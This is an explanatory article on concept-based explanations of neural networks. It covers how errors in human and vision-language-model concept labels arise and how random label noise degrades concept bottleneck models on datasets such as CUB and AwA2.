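# Concept-based explanations with wrong labels: how errors in human and machine annotations spread, and what can be done about them

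## What are concept-based explanations, and what do they need labels for?

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network does in terms of properties that people can name and recognise. For example, an image classifier that identifies bird species from pixel values computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret just by looking at them. A concept-based explanation links some of these activations, or patterns in them, to concepts such as "black wings" or "striped". The links come from concept labels, which record whether a given example shows a given concept. People write most of these labels, though researchers increasingly use other models to write them.

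Concept-based explanations come from two families of methods. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. Methods in the other family take a network that has already been trained without concepts and look for concepts in its activations.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that classifies a medium-sized black bird with a black beak as a crow. If someone changes the size to large and leaves the other concepts as they are, the classification may change to raven. Concept-based explanations are attractive because a birdwatcher can follow this reasoning and dispute it.

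### Concept bottleneck models

The design existed before its name did, with versions for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate than these early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with a simple way to turn almost any network into one of these models. The concept predictor $g$ takes an image $x$ and returns $k$ numbers, one for each concept. The answer predictor $f$ takes those $k$ numbers and returns the answer, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. Because $f$ never receives the image, it can only use information about the bird that is in the $k$ concept scores. In practice $g$ is a large image network with one layer resized to $k$ units, and $f$ is often a single linear layer.

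Training requires an image $x$, the correct answer $y$ and a list $c$ of concept labels, each 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent". The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The term $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_C$ penalises concept predictions that disagree with the concept labels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_C$. For yes-or-no concepts, $L_C$ is usually the cross-entropy. If the model gives a concept the probability $p$, the penalty is $-\ln p$ when the label is "present" and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is "absent". For a prediction of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the label is "present" and 2.3 if it is "absent".

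Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, while $f$ separately learns to predict answers from the concept labels. $f$ receives the output of $g$ only at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the predictions of $g$. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the whole loss. A joint model approaches an ordinary classifier as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, and a sequential model as $\lambda$ grows.

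The training method determines where a wrong concept label can do harm. In independent training, the label is used twice, as a target for $g$ and as an input to $f$. In sequential training, $f$ is trained on $g$'s predictions, so the error affects $f$ only to the extent that $g$ has learned it. In joint training, the answer term in the loss can move a concept score away from its labels, which may keep the answer correct but make the score a worse measure of the concept.

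In Koh and colleagues' experiments, all three bottleneck models were less accurate than an ordinary network at identifying birds, but at least as accurate at grading osteoarthritis from knee x-rays. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of bird photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the other two. For the x-rays, the bottleneck models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints.

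### Reading an explanation and correcting it

When $f$ is linear, the score of each species $s$ is a weighted sum of the concept scores, $\sum_j w_{s,j}\,\hat{c}_j$, plus a constant, and the model predicts the species with the highest score. The explanation is the list of terms in that sum.

Suppose the weights for "raven" are 2 for "large" and 1 each for "black wings" and "black beak", while the weights for "crow" are −1, 1.5 and 1.5. For a photograph, $g$ returns 0.2 for "large" and 0.9 for each of the other two concepts. The raven score is then 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.2 and the crow score is −0.2 + 1.35 + 1.35 = 2.5, so the model predicts "crow". The wings and beak added more to the crow score than to the raven score, and the score for "large" was too low for the raven to make up the difference.

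Analysts also read the weights alone to see what a model relies on for a class in general. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, ranked the concepts for the Le Conte sparrow by the absolute size of their weights. In a model trained on clean labels, the top five included "white upperparts" and "grey back", which a birdwatcher could check.

In an intervention, a person corrects a predicted concept at test time by replacing $\hat{c}_j$ with the true value, and $f$ recomputes the answer without retraining. If a birdwatcher knows that the bird in the photograph is large, she sets that concept to 1. The raven score rises to 3.8, the crow score falls to 1.7, and the answer changes.

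Correcting two concepts on the knee x-rays cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together on the birds, since someone who can see a wing can give its colour in one step. They called the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

Interventions also assume that each score measures the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model on the x-rays with a very small $\lambda$, so the concept labels had little influence on training. Giving this model the true concept values made its answers slightly worse.

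### Explaining a network that is already trained

For a network without a concept layer, the usual tool is the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the network's activations that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find "black wings" in a bird classifier, an analyst collects pictures of birds with black wings and a set of other pictures, then fits a linear boundary between the two sets' activations in one layer. The CAV is perpendicular to that boundary, and the analyst can test whether a small step along it raises the network's score for "raven".

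The labelled examples define the concept word and don't change the network. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 images from a search engine. With so few images, an analyst can try out a new concept in an afternoon, but a handful of badly chosen pictures makes up a large share of the definition. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that the vector takes its name from the label on the example set, and that whoever uses the name assumes it describes the vector completely and accurately.

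The drawback of this flexibility is that a network that never trained on a concept may not represent it cleanly. Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of their ordinary bird network, and the classifiers got 9.3% of concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

### The benchmark datasets

Four collections of images recur throughout this research.

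| Dataset | Images | Concepts | Answer to predict | Concept labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 bird photographs | 112 | one of 200 species | the species, after voting |
| AwA2 | 37,322 animal photographs | 85 | one of 50 animals | the kind of animal |
| CelebA | about 200,000 celebrity faces | up to 40 | varies by study | the single image |
| Shapes3D | 83,000 computer renderings, in one common set-up | 42 | whether a red pill is present | the single image |

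CUB, from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011), originally had 312 yes-or-no attributes for every photograph. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. They then kept only the concepts that at least ten species share, which left 112. Most later work uses this version. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which the networks inside these models usually train first, so accuracy figures on CUB may be slightly too high.

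Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) comes from *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which compares methods for recognising kinds of animals that were absent from a model's training data. The dataset assigns attributes to each kind of animal, so every zebra has the same list.

CelebA, from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), has labels for each individual face, such as hair colour, glasses and smiling. It has no fixed prediction task, so researchers choose their own, and CelebA results from two papers may concern quite different tasks. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, predict the gender label from the other 39 labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues combine eight attributes into 256 classes and give the model only six of those attributes as concepts, so that the concepts cannot fully determine the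 class.

Shapes3D consists of pictures of simple objects that vary in shape, colour and orientation. A program draws the pictures, so their concept values are known exactly, which is not possible with photographs.

### Measuring concepts, and the trouble with rare ones

Task accuracy is the share of final answers that match the reference labels, the labels a study treats as correct. Concept accuracy, which is easy to misread, is the share of predicted concept values that match their reference labels, averaged over concepts.

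The rarest concepts kept after filtering CUB apply to ten of its 200 species. Each species has roughly the same number of photographs, so about 95% of the photographs lack such a concept. A model that always answers "absent" therefore reaches about 95% accuracy on it without ever detecting it. Across all the CUB concepts, there is on average about one "present" label for every nine "absent" ones, so always answering "absent" scores around 90% overall. The 96.5% that Park and colleagues report for a model with clean labels should be compared with this 90%, not with the 50% expected from random guessing.

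Accuracy alone can hide how much a classifier has learned. The linear classifiers that Koh and colleagues fitted to their ordinary network were about 91% accurate, barely better than a model that always answers "absent". But their average F1 score, which combines the share of "present" predictions that are right with the share of present cases found, was 0.77, while a model that always answers "absent" gets zero. The bottleneck models reached 0.92. For CelebA, *Facial Attributes* (2018) includes such a strategy as a baseline called "Trivial", and more papers could do the same.

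Debole and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for concepts instead. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a model that returns the same score for every image gets 0.5, however rare the concept is. AUC also works for models that return similarity scores rather than yes-or-no decisions.

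Some models represent each concept by a whole list of numbers, and for these Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues devised the concept alignment score (CAS). For each concept $i$ they group the test images into $\rho$ clusters, using only the model's representation of that concept. They then check how uniform the reference labels are within each cluster:

$$h_i(\rho) = 1 - \frac{H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)}{H(C_i)}$$

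Here $H(C_i)$ is the entropy of the concept's reference labels, which measures how uncertain we are about an image's label before we know its cluster, and $H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we do. The score $h$ is 1 if every cluster contains only "present" or only "absent" images, and 0 if every cluster has the same mixture as the whole test set. The CAS is the average of $h$ over all concepts and many values of $\rho$, and papers often give it as a percentage.

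A high CAS is weaker evidence than it looks, at least on CUB, where a network without any concept training scored 82.1, slightly above two standard concept bottleneck models at 81.2 and 80.8. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that this is because many CUB concepts belong to only a few species, so a network that sorts birds by species also sorts them by concept. On their CelebA task, where the concepts are more balanced, the network without concept training scored lowest.

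None of these measures can be more reliable than the reference labels it uses. Koh and colleagues concede that birds of one species can differ by sex and age, and that a branch may hide the relevant part. If $g$ correctly predicts that an unusual bird lacks its species' typical colour, the prediction is scored as a mistake against the voted CUB label. High concept accuracy also doesn't rule out that a score carries other information, including information about the answer that is unrelated to the concept (leakage). *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the high accuracy of classifiers fitted to trained networks often depends on spurious correlations.

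### Why a wrong concept label matters more than a wrong class label

Wrong labels make an ordinary classifier's answers worse, and in a concept bottleneck model they can also change what the explanation means. A particular output of $g$ stands for "large" only because it was trained to match the labels for that concept. Park and colleagues similarly describe label noise as directly corrupting the bottleneck, on which both the prediction and its explanation depend. To study this, they flip each concept label with a fixed probability, the noise rate $\gamma$.

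Suppose the people who labelled the crows and ravens tended to tick "large" whenever a bird filled the frame. The output named "large" would then respond to close-ups. The model might still classify the birds accurately if photographers happen to get closer to ravens, and its explanation would still be "raven, because it is large". If a birdwatcher then set "large" to 1 for a distant raven, the correction would be true of the bird, but the weights of $f$ would have been fitted to how close the camera was.

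Because many species share each concept, correct labels from one species can outweigh wrong ones from another. Koh and colleagues saw a related benefit when they pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%, a difference they attributed to each concept having appeared against many backgrounds in training. But sharing doesn't help if labellers make the same mistake wherever the concept occurs, because the labels for every species then repeat the error.

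With concept activation vectors, wrong labels affect only the explanation, which makes the errors harder to notice. The network is trained before the concept examples are collected, so its predictions don't change. An analyst who uses a mislabelled set of "large" birds gets a misleading explanation of the network but sees no drop in task accuracy that would reveal the error.

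## Where do errors in concept labels come from?

Labellers make mistakes, but many wrong concept labels have other causes. Sometimes the photograph doesn't show the body part being labelled, or two people understand a colour word differently. Researchers also introduce errors when they copy labels from one image to another or crop images for training. Models increasingly replace human labellers, and they have their own weaknesses.

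### Labels written by people

Each of CUB's original labels came from a single crowdworker, and Koh and colleagues point out that these workers weren't birding experts. Some of the noise comes from workers using different words for the same colour. One worker labels a reddish-brown belly "red", while another labels it "rufous", the birdwatcher's word for reddish brown. Both saw the colour correctly, but a model trained on their labels gets conflicting data about the same belly colour.

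In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute further errors to tiredness and subjective judgement. They cite an audit that found wrong labels on 12% of the animal photographs in ImageNet's validation set, and they expect concept labels to be worse. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because ImageNet needs only one label per photograph, while CUB's workers had to judge 312 attributes for each bird.

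Koh and colleagues' majority vote within each species deals well with careless mistakes. CUB has about 59 photographs per species. If workers get a clearly visible attribute wrong one time in five, independently of each other, the chance that more than half of them are wrong is below one in a million. But the vote can't correct a mistake that most workers share. If 60% of them call a rufous belly red, every bird of that species is labelled red-bellied. If 45% choose "red" and 45% choose "rufous", neither colour has a majority, so the species is labelled with neither.

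The voted label describes the species, so it can be false of a particular photograph. Suppose the vote gives a species a forked tail. If a branch hides the tail in one photograph, the label is still "forked tail: present", and the loss penalises the concept predictor $g$ for not predicting it. To match this label, $g$ has to recognise the species from the rest of the bird and infer the tail. Similarly, if only the males of a species have a red crown, and 40% of its photographs show males, every male gets the label "red crown: absent".

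CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues used this information only to make their simulated interventions more realistic, not in training. When a test photograph didn't show a concept, they set the corrected value to 0, whatever the species label was. A hidden tail could therefore count as forked in training but not in an intervention. AwA2 also labels whole kinds of animals, and Penaloza and colleagues note that its images may not match their labels either.

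Training can create such mismatches even when every label fits its original photograph. Image networks usually train on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which discourages them from memorising irrelevant details such as an object's position. Koh and colleagues cropped, flipped and recoloured their bird photographs at random. If a crop cuts off the tail, the label "forked tail: present" stays. The program draws a new crop each time it uses the photograph, so the same label may be right in one round of training and wrong in the next. Penaloza and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes some mislabelling inevitable, however good the original labels are. Most of these errors mark a missing part as present, because cropping can't add parts to a picture.

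Expert labels can have gaps too. In the knee x-ray data, two radiologists graded the overall severity of each case, and a third settled many of their disagreements. Only one reader assessed most of the individual concepts, including bone spurs. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collected the x-rays, assessed these concepts only in people who had reached severity grade 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody looked. Because of these zeros, the concepts couldn't separate most grade 0 x-rays from grade 1 x-rays, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

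### When the labeller isn't sure

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how confident the labeller was. CUB's workers did record their confidence, by marking each group of attributes, such as wing colour, as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied how useful these marks are and then collected more detailed ones.

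The mark "probably" is hard to turn into a number, because one worker might mean 60% and another 90%. It's also unclear which attributes the doubt applies to. Someone might be certain that a beak isn't rounded, but think there's a 70% chance that it's dagger-shaped and a 30% chance that it's pointed. Collins and colleagues tried several ways of quantifying "probably" when they simulated interventions on bird classifiers. Task accuracy sometimes changed greatly depending on which number they used, and on whether they spread the doubt over every attribute in a group or only a few.

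To avoid this guesswork, the researchers recruited 89 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and asked them for probabilities directly. Each participant went through all 28 groups of attributes for each of two bird photographs, which produced 4,984 answers in total. For each group, participants selected every attribute that seemed plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. The researchers' own models had repeatedly misclassified about half of the photographs, so the resulting dataset, CUB-S, is harder than CUB as a whole.

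Participants tended to give unlikely attributes too little probability and likely ones too much, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suspect that people saved effort by rounding up and by leaving out some possible options. Participants also rarely chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even for birds that were buff. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that attributes they called 70% likely were present about 70% of the time, but a few were far off. Easy answers, such as a probability of zero that the bird is purple, also improve the average calibration.

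These calibration figures need some care, because Collins and colleagues scored participants against CUB's original labels, averaged over each species. A participant who couldn't see a wing and spread the probability over several shapes could be right about the photograph and still be marked wrong. However, Collins and colleagues also checked answers by hand and found some that were simply wrong.

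Concept models trained only on yes-or-no labels performed poorly when a simulated person gave uncertain corrections. Training on probabilities helped, but too much uncertainty in the training labels made the results worse. When the corrections came from real people's answers in CUB-S, some of them turned a correct classification into an incorrect one.

### Labels written by models

The 4,984 answers in CUB-S cover at most 178 photographs, so labelling a large dataset this carefully would be very expensive. Many researchers therefore get their concept labels from vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together.

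Label-free CBM takes its labels from CLIP, a VLM that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts an image $x$ into one list of numbers, $E_X(x)$, and a phrase $t_j$, such as "black wings", into another, $E_T(t_j)$. The concept label is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, or a variant of it:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \cos\big(E_X(x),\, E_T(t_j)\big)$$

In the procedure Debole and colleagues describe, a language model first suggests concepts that would help to identify each class. CLIP then scores each training image against each concept, and a concept layer learns to reproduce the scores. LaBo (Language in a Bottle) skips the concept layer and computes its answer directly from CLIP's scores, so CLIP must run on every new image.

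These scores measure how well a phrase goes with a picture, so they can be high even when the picture doesn't show the thing the phrase names. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a VLM that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Debole and colleagues add that CLIP is known for "erroneous agreements", high similarities where there should be a difference. The scores also have no natural dividing line between "present" and "absent", so anyone who needs yes-or-no labels has to choose a cut-off. The language model may also suggest concepts that a photograph can't show, such as "migrates in winter", and CLIP will still return a score for them.

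VLG-CBM (vision-language-guided CBM) instead uses an object detector, Grounding DINO. Given a phrase and an image, the detector draws a box around each region that seems to match the phrase and gives each box a confidence score. VLG-CBM uses the boxes to discard poor matches and trains its concept predictor on the remaining yes-or-no labels. It can also train on cut-outs of the boxed regions, which should make the concepts less dependent on the background. Boxes are easier to check than similarity scores because a person can see whether the box for "black wings" is around black wings.

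Raising a detector's confidence cut-off makes it miss more unclear examples, while lowering the cut-off makes it accept more things that merely look similar. *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues, 2026) points out that parts are harder for such detectors than whole objects. Many bird concepts describe parts. Detectors also do worse on images unlike the ones they learned from. When Schmalwasser and colleagues ran Grounding DINO on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes on white backgrounds, it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but did poorly at finding other concepts.

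The simplest method is to show a VLM the image and ask whether it contains the concept, as Debole and colleagues do with LLaVA. The researcher doesn't have to choose a cut-off, but VLMs sometimes hallucinate, which here means answering "yes" when the concept is absent. If the researcher asks each question separately, the answers can also contradict each other. For example, the model could answer "yes" to both "Is the wing entirely black?" and "Is the wing entirely white?"

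A VLM given only the name of a concept may also understand it differently from the researcher. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a pipeline that shows the model reference images of a concept before asking about new ones. These images make the meaning clearer, but they can also mislead the model if some of them show something else. To test this effect, the researchers mixed images of another concept into the reference set. They measured the accuracy of the answers against the labels in CUB, but warn that these labels may be too noisy to show how good the answers are.

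Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested a related ability, naming the contents of a box. They gave four VLMs of 7 to 32 billion parameters an image with the correct box already drawn, and usually a list of names to choose from. The models' answers exactly matched the dataset's name for 62% to 88% of whole objects. Parts were harder to name, and in a preliminary test the largest model got 44% of them right from small crops and 51% from enlarged ones. Larger models may do better, but the test was easier than ordinary labelling in one respect, since the VLMs didn't have to find the region themselves.

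Labels for medical images often come from text. CheXpert is a large collection of chest x-rays labeled by a rule-based program that searches the radiologists' reports for findings such as fractures and lung lesions. Negation is a typical difficulty, because "no sign of fracture" contains the word "fracture". Reports also leave things out. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may not mention an old fracture, so a finding missing from the report isn't necessarily absent. When Collins and colleagues used CheXpert, they entered 0.5 for uncertain findings and 0 for unknown ones, which treats an unknown finding as absent. They also point out that you can't tell from the "uncertain" label whether the radiologist was unsure or the program had trouble extracting the finding.

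A language model can do the same job as the rules and should handle unusual wording better. But it may add a finding that often accompanies the ones in the report, even though the radiologist never mentioned it. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) considers hallucinations of this general kind a major risk when language models supply concept labels.

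### When the labeller already knows the answer

A further problem with Li and Huai's own pipeline is that an image's correct class determines which concepts the detector looks for. A language model first lists concepts for each class, given prompts such as "List the most important features for recognizing something as a 'goldfish'." For each training image, Grounding DINO then searches only for the concepts listed for that image's class. Li and Huai keep the detections that pass a calibrated confidence threshold and label every other concept "absent".

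Suppose the list for ravens includes "shaggy throat" and the list for crows doesn't. A crow with ruffled throat feathers will be labeled "absent" for "shaggy throat" because the detector never checked for it, while a raven in the same pose can be labeled "present". The two throats may look almost identical in the photographs, but the labels differ because the birds' species were already known and determined which list the detector used.

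Restricting the search to concepts listed for the correct class saves time and prevents some mistakes, such as finding a dorsal fin on a crow. But it changes what "present" means: the detector found the concept, and the concept was on the list for the correct class. If "shaggy throat" is only on the raven's list, a "present" label for it shows that the bird is a raven. A concept predictor can match such labels by recognising the species first and then predicting the concepts on that species' list, which reverses the order that a concept bottleneck model is supposed to follow. A model that does this has to infer the species in each new photograph, so a mistake about the species can affect several concepts at once.

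CUB's majority vote makes the concept labels depend even more on the class, because the species alone determines all 112 of them. In Li and Huai's pipeline, the detector can still mark a listed concept as missing from a particular photograph.

### Random and systematic errors

The errors described so far differ in what makes a label more likely to be wrong.

| Kind of error | What affects the chance of a wrong label | Example |
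|---|---|---|
| Random | at most, whether the concept is truly present | a worker clicks the wrong box |
| Class-dependent | the correct answer for the example | nobody checks a healthy knee for bone spurs |
| Example-dependent | something else in the example | a VLM reports a boat because it detects water |
| Difference of meaning | the definition the labeller has in mind | "red" or "rufous" |

If $c$ is the true value of a concept, $\tilde{c}$ its label, $x$ the image and $y$ the correct answer, an error is random when

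$$P(\tilde{c} \neq c \mid x, y, c) = P(\tilde{c} \neq c \mid c)$$

In other words, once we know whether the concept is present, the probability that its label is wrong doesn't depend on the image or the answer. In the simplest case, this probability is the same for present and absent concepts and equals the noise rate $\gamma$. Class-dependent and example-dependent errors are both systematic, and they often occur together. The hidden forked tail in CUB gets a wrong label both because a branch covers it in the photograph and because the bird belongs to a species that was labeled fork-tailed by vote.

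A difference of meaning fits the formula less well, because the labellers disagree about what $c$ is. Each may apply their own definition with perfect consistency. Collecting more labels from the same people will give a more precise measure of their disagreement but won't resolve it, whereas a colour chart might.

Schmalwasser and colleagues work out when wrong labels lead a model astray. They consider a network that has finished training, with activations $a(x)$, to which a researcher adds a simple concept layer. Suppose this layer has learned to fit the wrong labels as well as it can. If we now measure its loss against the true labels, the slope of that loss is proportional to

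$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c(x))\, a(x)\big]$$

This expression is zero when the errors are unrelated to the activations and cancel out on average, and correct labels would then have moved the layer to the same place. But if a VLM reports a boat wherever there is water, its errors correlate with the activations for water. The expression is then not zero, and the "boat" score partly measures water.

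They tested this on Elements, where they knew the true concept values. After they flipped a quarter of the correct labels at random, the concept layer's predictions still matched the truth 98% of the time. The layer had enough information to learn each concept because images with the concept were still labeled "present" three times out of four, compared with one time in four for images without it. When CLIP supplied the labels, the predictions matched the truth only 56% of the time.

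The errors made by CLIP and Grounding DINO also correlated with the network's activations, at about 0.15 and 0.14 on average, while random flips showed almost no correlation. This supports the idea that VLM errors are systematic, but the difference between 98% and 56% doesn't show how much harm comes from their being systematic, since CLIP may also have made more errors. Geometric shapes on white backgrounds are also an unusually hard test for models trained on natural images.

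### Why labels for rare concepts are less reliable than they look

Even random errors can ruin the labels for a rare concept. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images, like the rarest ones in the filtered version of CUB. A labeller finds it in 90% of the images that have it (the sensitivity) and correctly reports its absence in 95% of the images that don't (the specificity). For 10,000 images, the expected results are:

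| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "present" | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Labelled "absent" | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The labels are right for 450 + 9,025 = 9,475 images, an accuracy of 94.75%. But only 450 of the 925 "present" labels are right, about 49%. The labeller wrongly labels just 5% of the images without the concept as "present", but these images are nineteen times as common as images with it, so the 5% amounts to 475 wrong labels.

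In general, if a concept has prevalence $\pi$, and the labeller has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, the share of "present" labels that are right is

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-t)(1-\pi)}$$

For a concept present in half of the images, about 95% of the same labeller's "present" labels would be correct. For the rare concept, finding every true case would raise this share only from 49% to 51%, while raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would bring it to 83%. When a concept is rare, avoiding false detections therefore helps far more than finding the last few true cases.

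Overall accuracy does not reveal this, since a labeller that always answered "absent" would score 95%, slightly better than the one in the table. Random flips have a similar effect. With $\gamma = 0.05$, half of the "present" labels for this concept would be false.

Common training methods can make false "present" labels more influential. Koh and colleagues gave the rarer "present" labels extra weight in the loss because their models might otherwise have learned to answer "absent" most of the time. For the labels in the table, weighting by the ratio of "absent" to "present" labels would make each "present" label, including the 475 false ones, count almost ten times as much as an "absent" one.

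The same labels would be a poor source of examples for a concept activation vector. If an analyst picked 30 of the "present" images at random, about 15 wouldn't show the concept.

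## What do random label errors do to a concept bottleneck model?

When Park and colleagues flipped 40% of the concept labels in CUB, the share of birds that their model identified correctly fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. In theory, though, random errors are the easiest kind for a model to overcome. If a labeller flips each concept label with the same probability $\gamma$, whatever the photograph shows, a concept predictor can still learn the right yes-or-no answer for every concept, provided that $\gamma$ is below one half and there are enough photographs.

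### What the theory predicts

Let $\eta$ be the probability that a concept is present, given the image. It is close to 0 or 1 for a clear photograph and might be 0.6 for a blurred one. After the flips, a label can be "present" because the concept is there and the label stayed as it was, or because the concept is missing and the label changed. The probability of a "present" label is therefore

$$\tilde{\eta} = (1-\gamma)\,\eta + \gamma\,(1-\eta) = (1-2\gamma)\,\eta + \gamma$$

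If $\gamma$ is below 0.5, $\tilde{\eta}$ is above 0.5 exactly when $\eta$ is, so the best yes-or-no decision is the same for the flipped labels as for the true ones. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves this for any noise that leaves each example's most likely label unchanged.

Real concept predictors are imperfect and learn from limited data. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) bounds a classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. For random flips, the excess error on the true labels is at most the excess error on the flipped labels divided by $1-2\gamma$. A predictor that is 2 percentage points worse than the best possible one on the flipped labels could therefore be up to 3.3 points worse on the true labels at $\gamma = 0.2$, and up to 10 points worse at $\gamma = 0.4$.

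A model can also memorise the errors. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training photograph will be wrong 40% of the time at $\gamma = 0.4$, even if it always finds a bird with the same wings, because it copies the flipped labels too. Cannings and colleagues show that this kind of classifier handles label errors much better if it takes a vote among many similar examples and the number of voters grows with the dataset. A large image network can learn what similar photographs have in common, but it can also memorise individual labels if it trains for long enough.

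For some methods, even unlimited data can't make up for random label errors. Linear discriminant analysis draws a straight boundary between two classes, assuming that each forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Random flips usually leave this boundary in the wrong place unless the two classes are equally common. In one of Cannings and colleagues' examples, 10% of the points belong to the rarer class, and the researchers flip 30% of the labels. If we work out the boundaries for unlimited data, the best one finds about 46% of the rare points, while the one fitted to flipped labels finds about 16%. Image networks are more flexible and needn't make this mistake, but label errors might also cause them to miss more examples of rare concepts.

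Random label errors also distort the concept scores, a problem specific to bottleneck models because the answer predictor $f$ uses these scores and not just the yes-or-no decisions. A concept predictor that minimises the ordinary cross-entropy on the noisy labels learns $\tilde{\eta}$, not $\eta$. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the score that minimises this loss is 0.6 for a concept that is certainly present and 0.4 for one that is certainly absent.

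These compressed scores can change the answer even when every concept is on the right side of 0.5. In the earlier example, the weights for "large", "black wings" and "black beak" are 2, 1 and 1 in the raven score, and −1, 1.5 and 1.5 in the crow score. A small bird with black wings and a black beak has the true values 0, 1 and 1, which give the crow 3 points and the raven 2. The compressed scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 give the crow 1.4 points and the raven 2, so the model answers "raven". An answer predictor trained on compressed scores can adjust its weights to them, but an independently trained $f$ cannot, because its training data doesn't include them.

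### What happened to birds and other animals

Park and colleagues flipped each concept label independently with probability $\gamma$. Their concept predictor $g$ was an InceptionV3 image network pretrained on ImageNet, and $f$ was a single linear layer. They trained the two parts independently and averaged the results over three runs.

| Dataset | Measure | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.4$ |
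|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Task accuracy (%) | 74.3 | 50.4 | 4.0 |
| CUB | Concept accuracy (%) | 96.5 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| CUB | Concept alignment score | 84.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| AwA2 | Task accuracy (%) | 86.5 | 82.3 | 41.9 |
| AwA2 | Concept accuracy (%) | 78.5 | 78.1 | 75.3 |
| AwA2 | Concept alignment score | 76.4 | 75.0 | 68.5 |

On CUB, 10% noise lowered task accuracy to 57.7%. Concept accuracy fell less, but each bird has 112 concepts, so the model gets about 4 wrong per bird with clean labels, about 9 at 20% noise and about 16 at 40%. Two similar sparrows may differ in fewer concepts than the model gets wrong at these noise levels.

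At 85.4%, the model trained with 40% noise does little or no better than one that always answers "absent", on either of two estimates of how common the concepts are. If one label in ten is "present", always answering "absent" gives only about 11 mistakes per bird. The share of "present" labels may be higher for the 112 filtered concepts. Koh and colleagues' linear classifiers had an error rate of 9.3% and an F1 score of 0.77, which together suggest that at least 15% of the labels are "present". Always answering "absent" would then give 17 or more mistakes per bird.

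The concept alignment score fell to 58.4. This is far below the 82.1 that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' network scored without concept training, although the two studies used different networks. Sorting birds by species also raises this score, so part of the fall may reflect the model getting worse at telling species apart.

The label errors did much less damage on AwA2, probably because it has more photographs of each class. CUB's training set has about 30 photographs per species, and all photographs of a species have the same concept labels before the flips. At $\gamma = 0.4$, there is about a 10% chance that more than half of the 30 labels for a given concept are wrong, so even a majority vote over a species' photographs would get about 11 of its 112 concepts wrong. At $\gamma = 0.2$, that chance is below one in ten thousand. AwA2 has almost 750 photographs per animal, and a majority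 vote over several hundred labels would almost never be wrong, even at $\gamma = 0.4$.

The shortage of photographs especially affects the answer predictor $f$, because it has to learn the concepts of each species from that species' own photographs. The concept predictor $g$ can learn "black wings" from every species that has them. When Park and colleagues gave $f$ the correct value of every concept, it identified 99.8% of birds after training on clean labels, but only 53.1% after training with 40% noise. Mistakes by $g$ played no part in this test, so $f$ itself must have learned many species badly.

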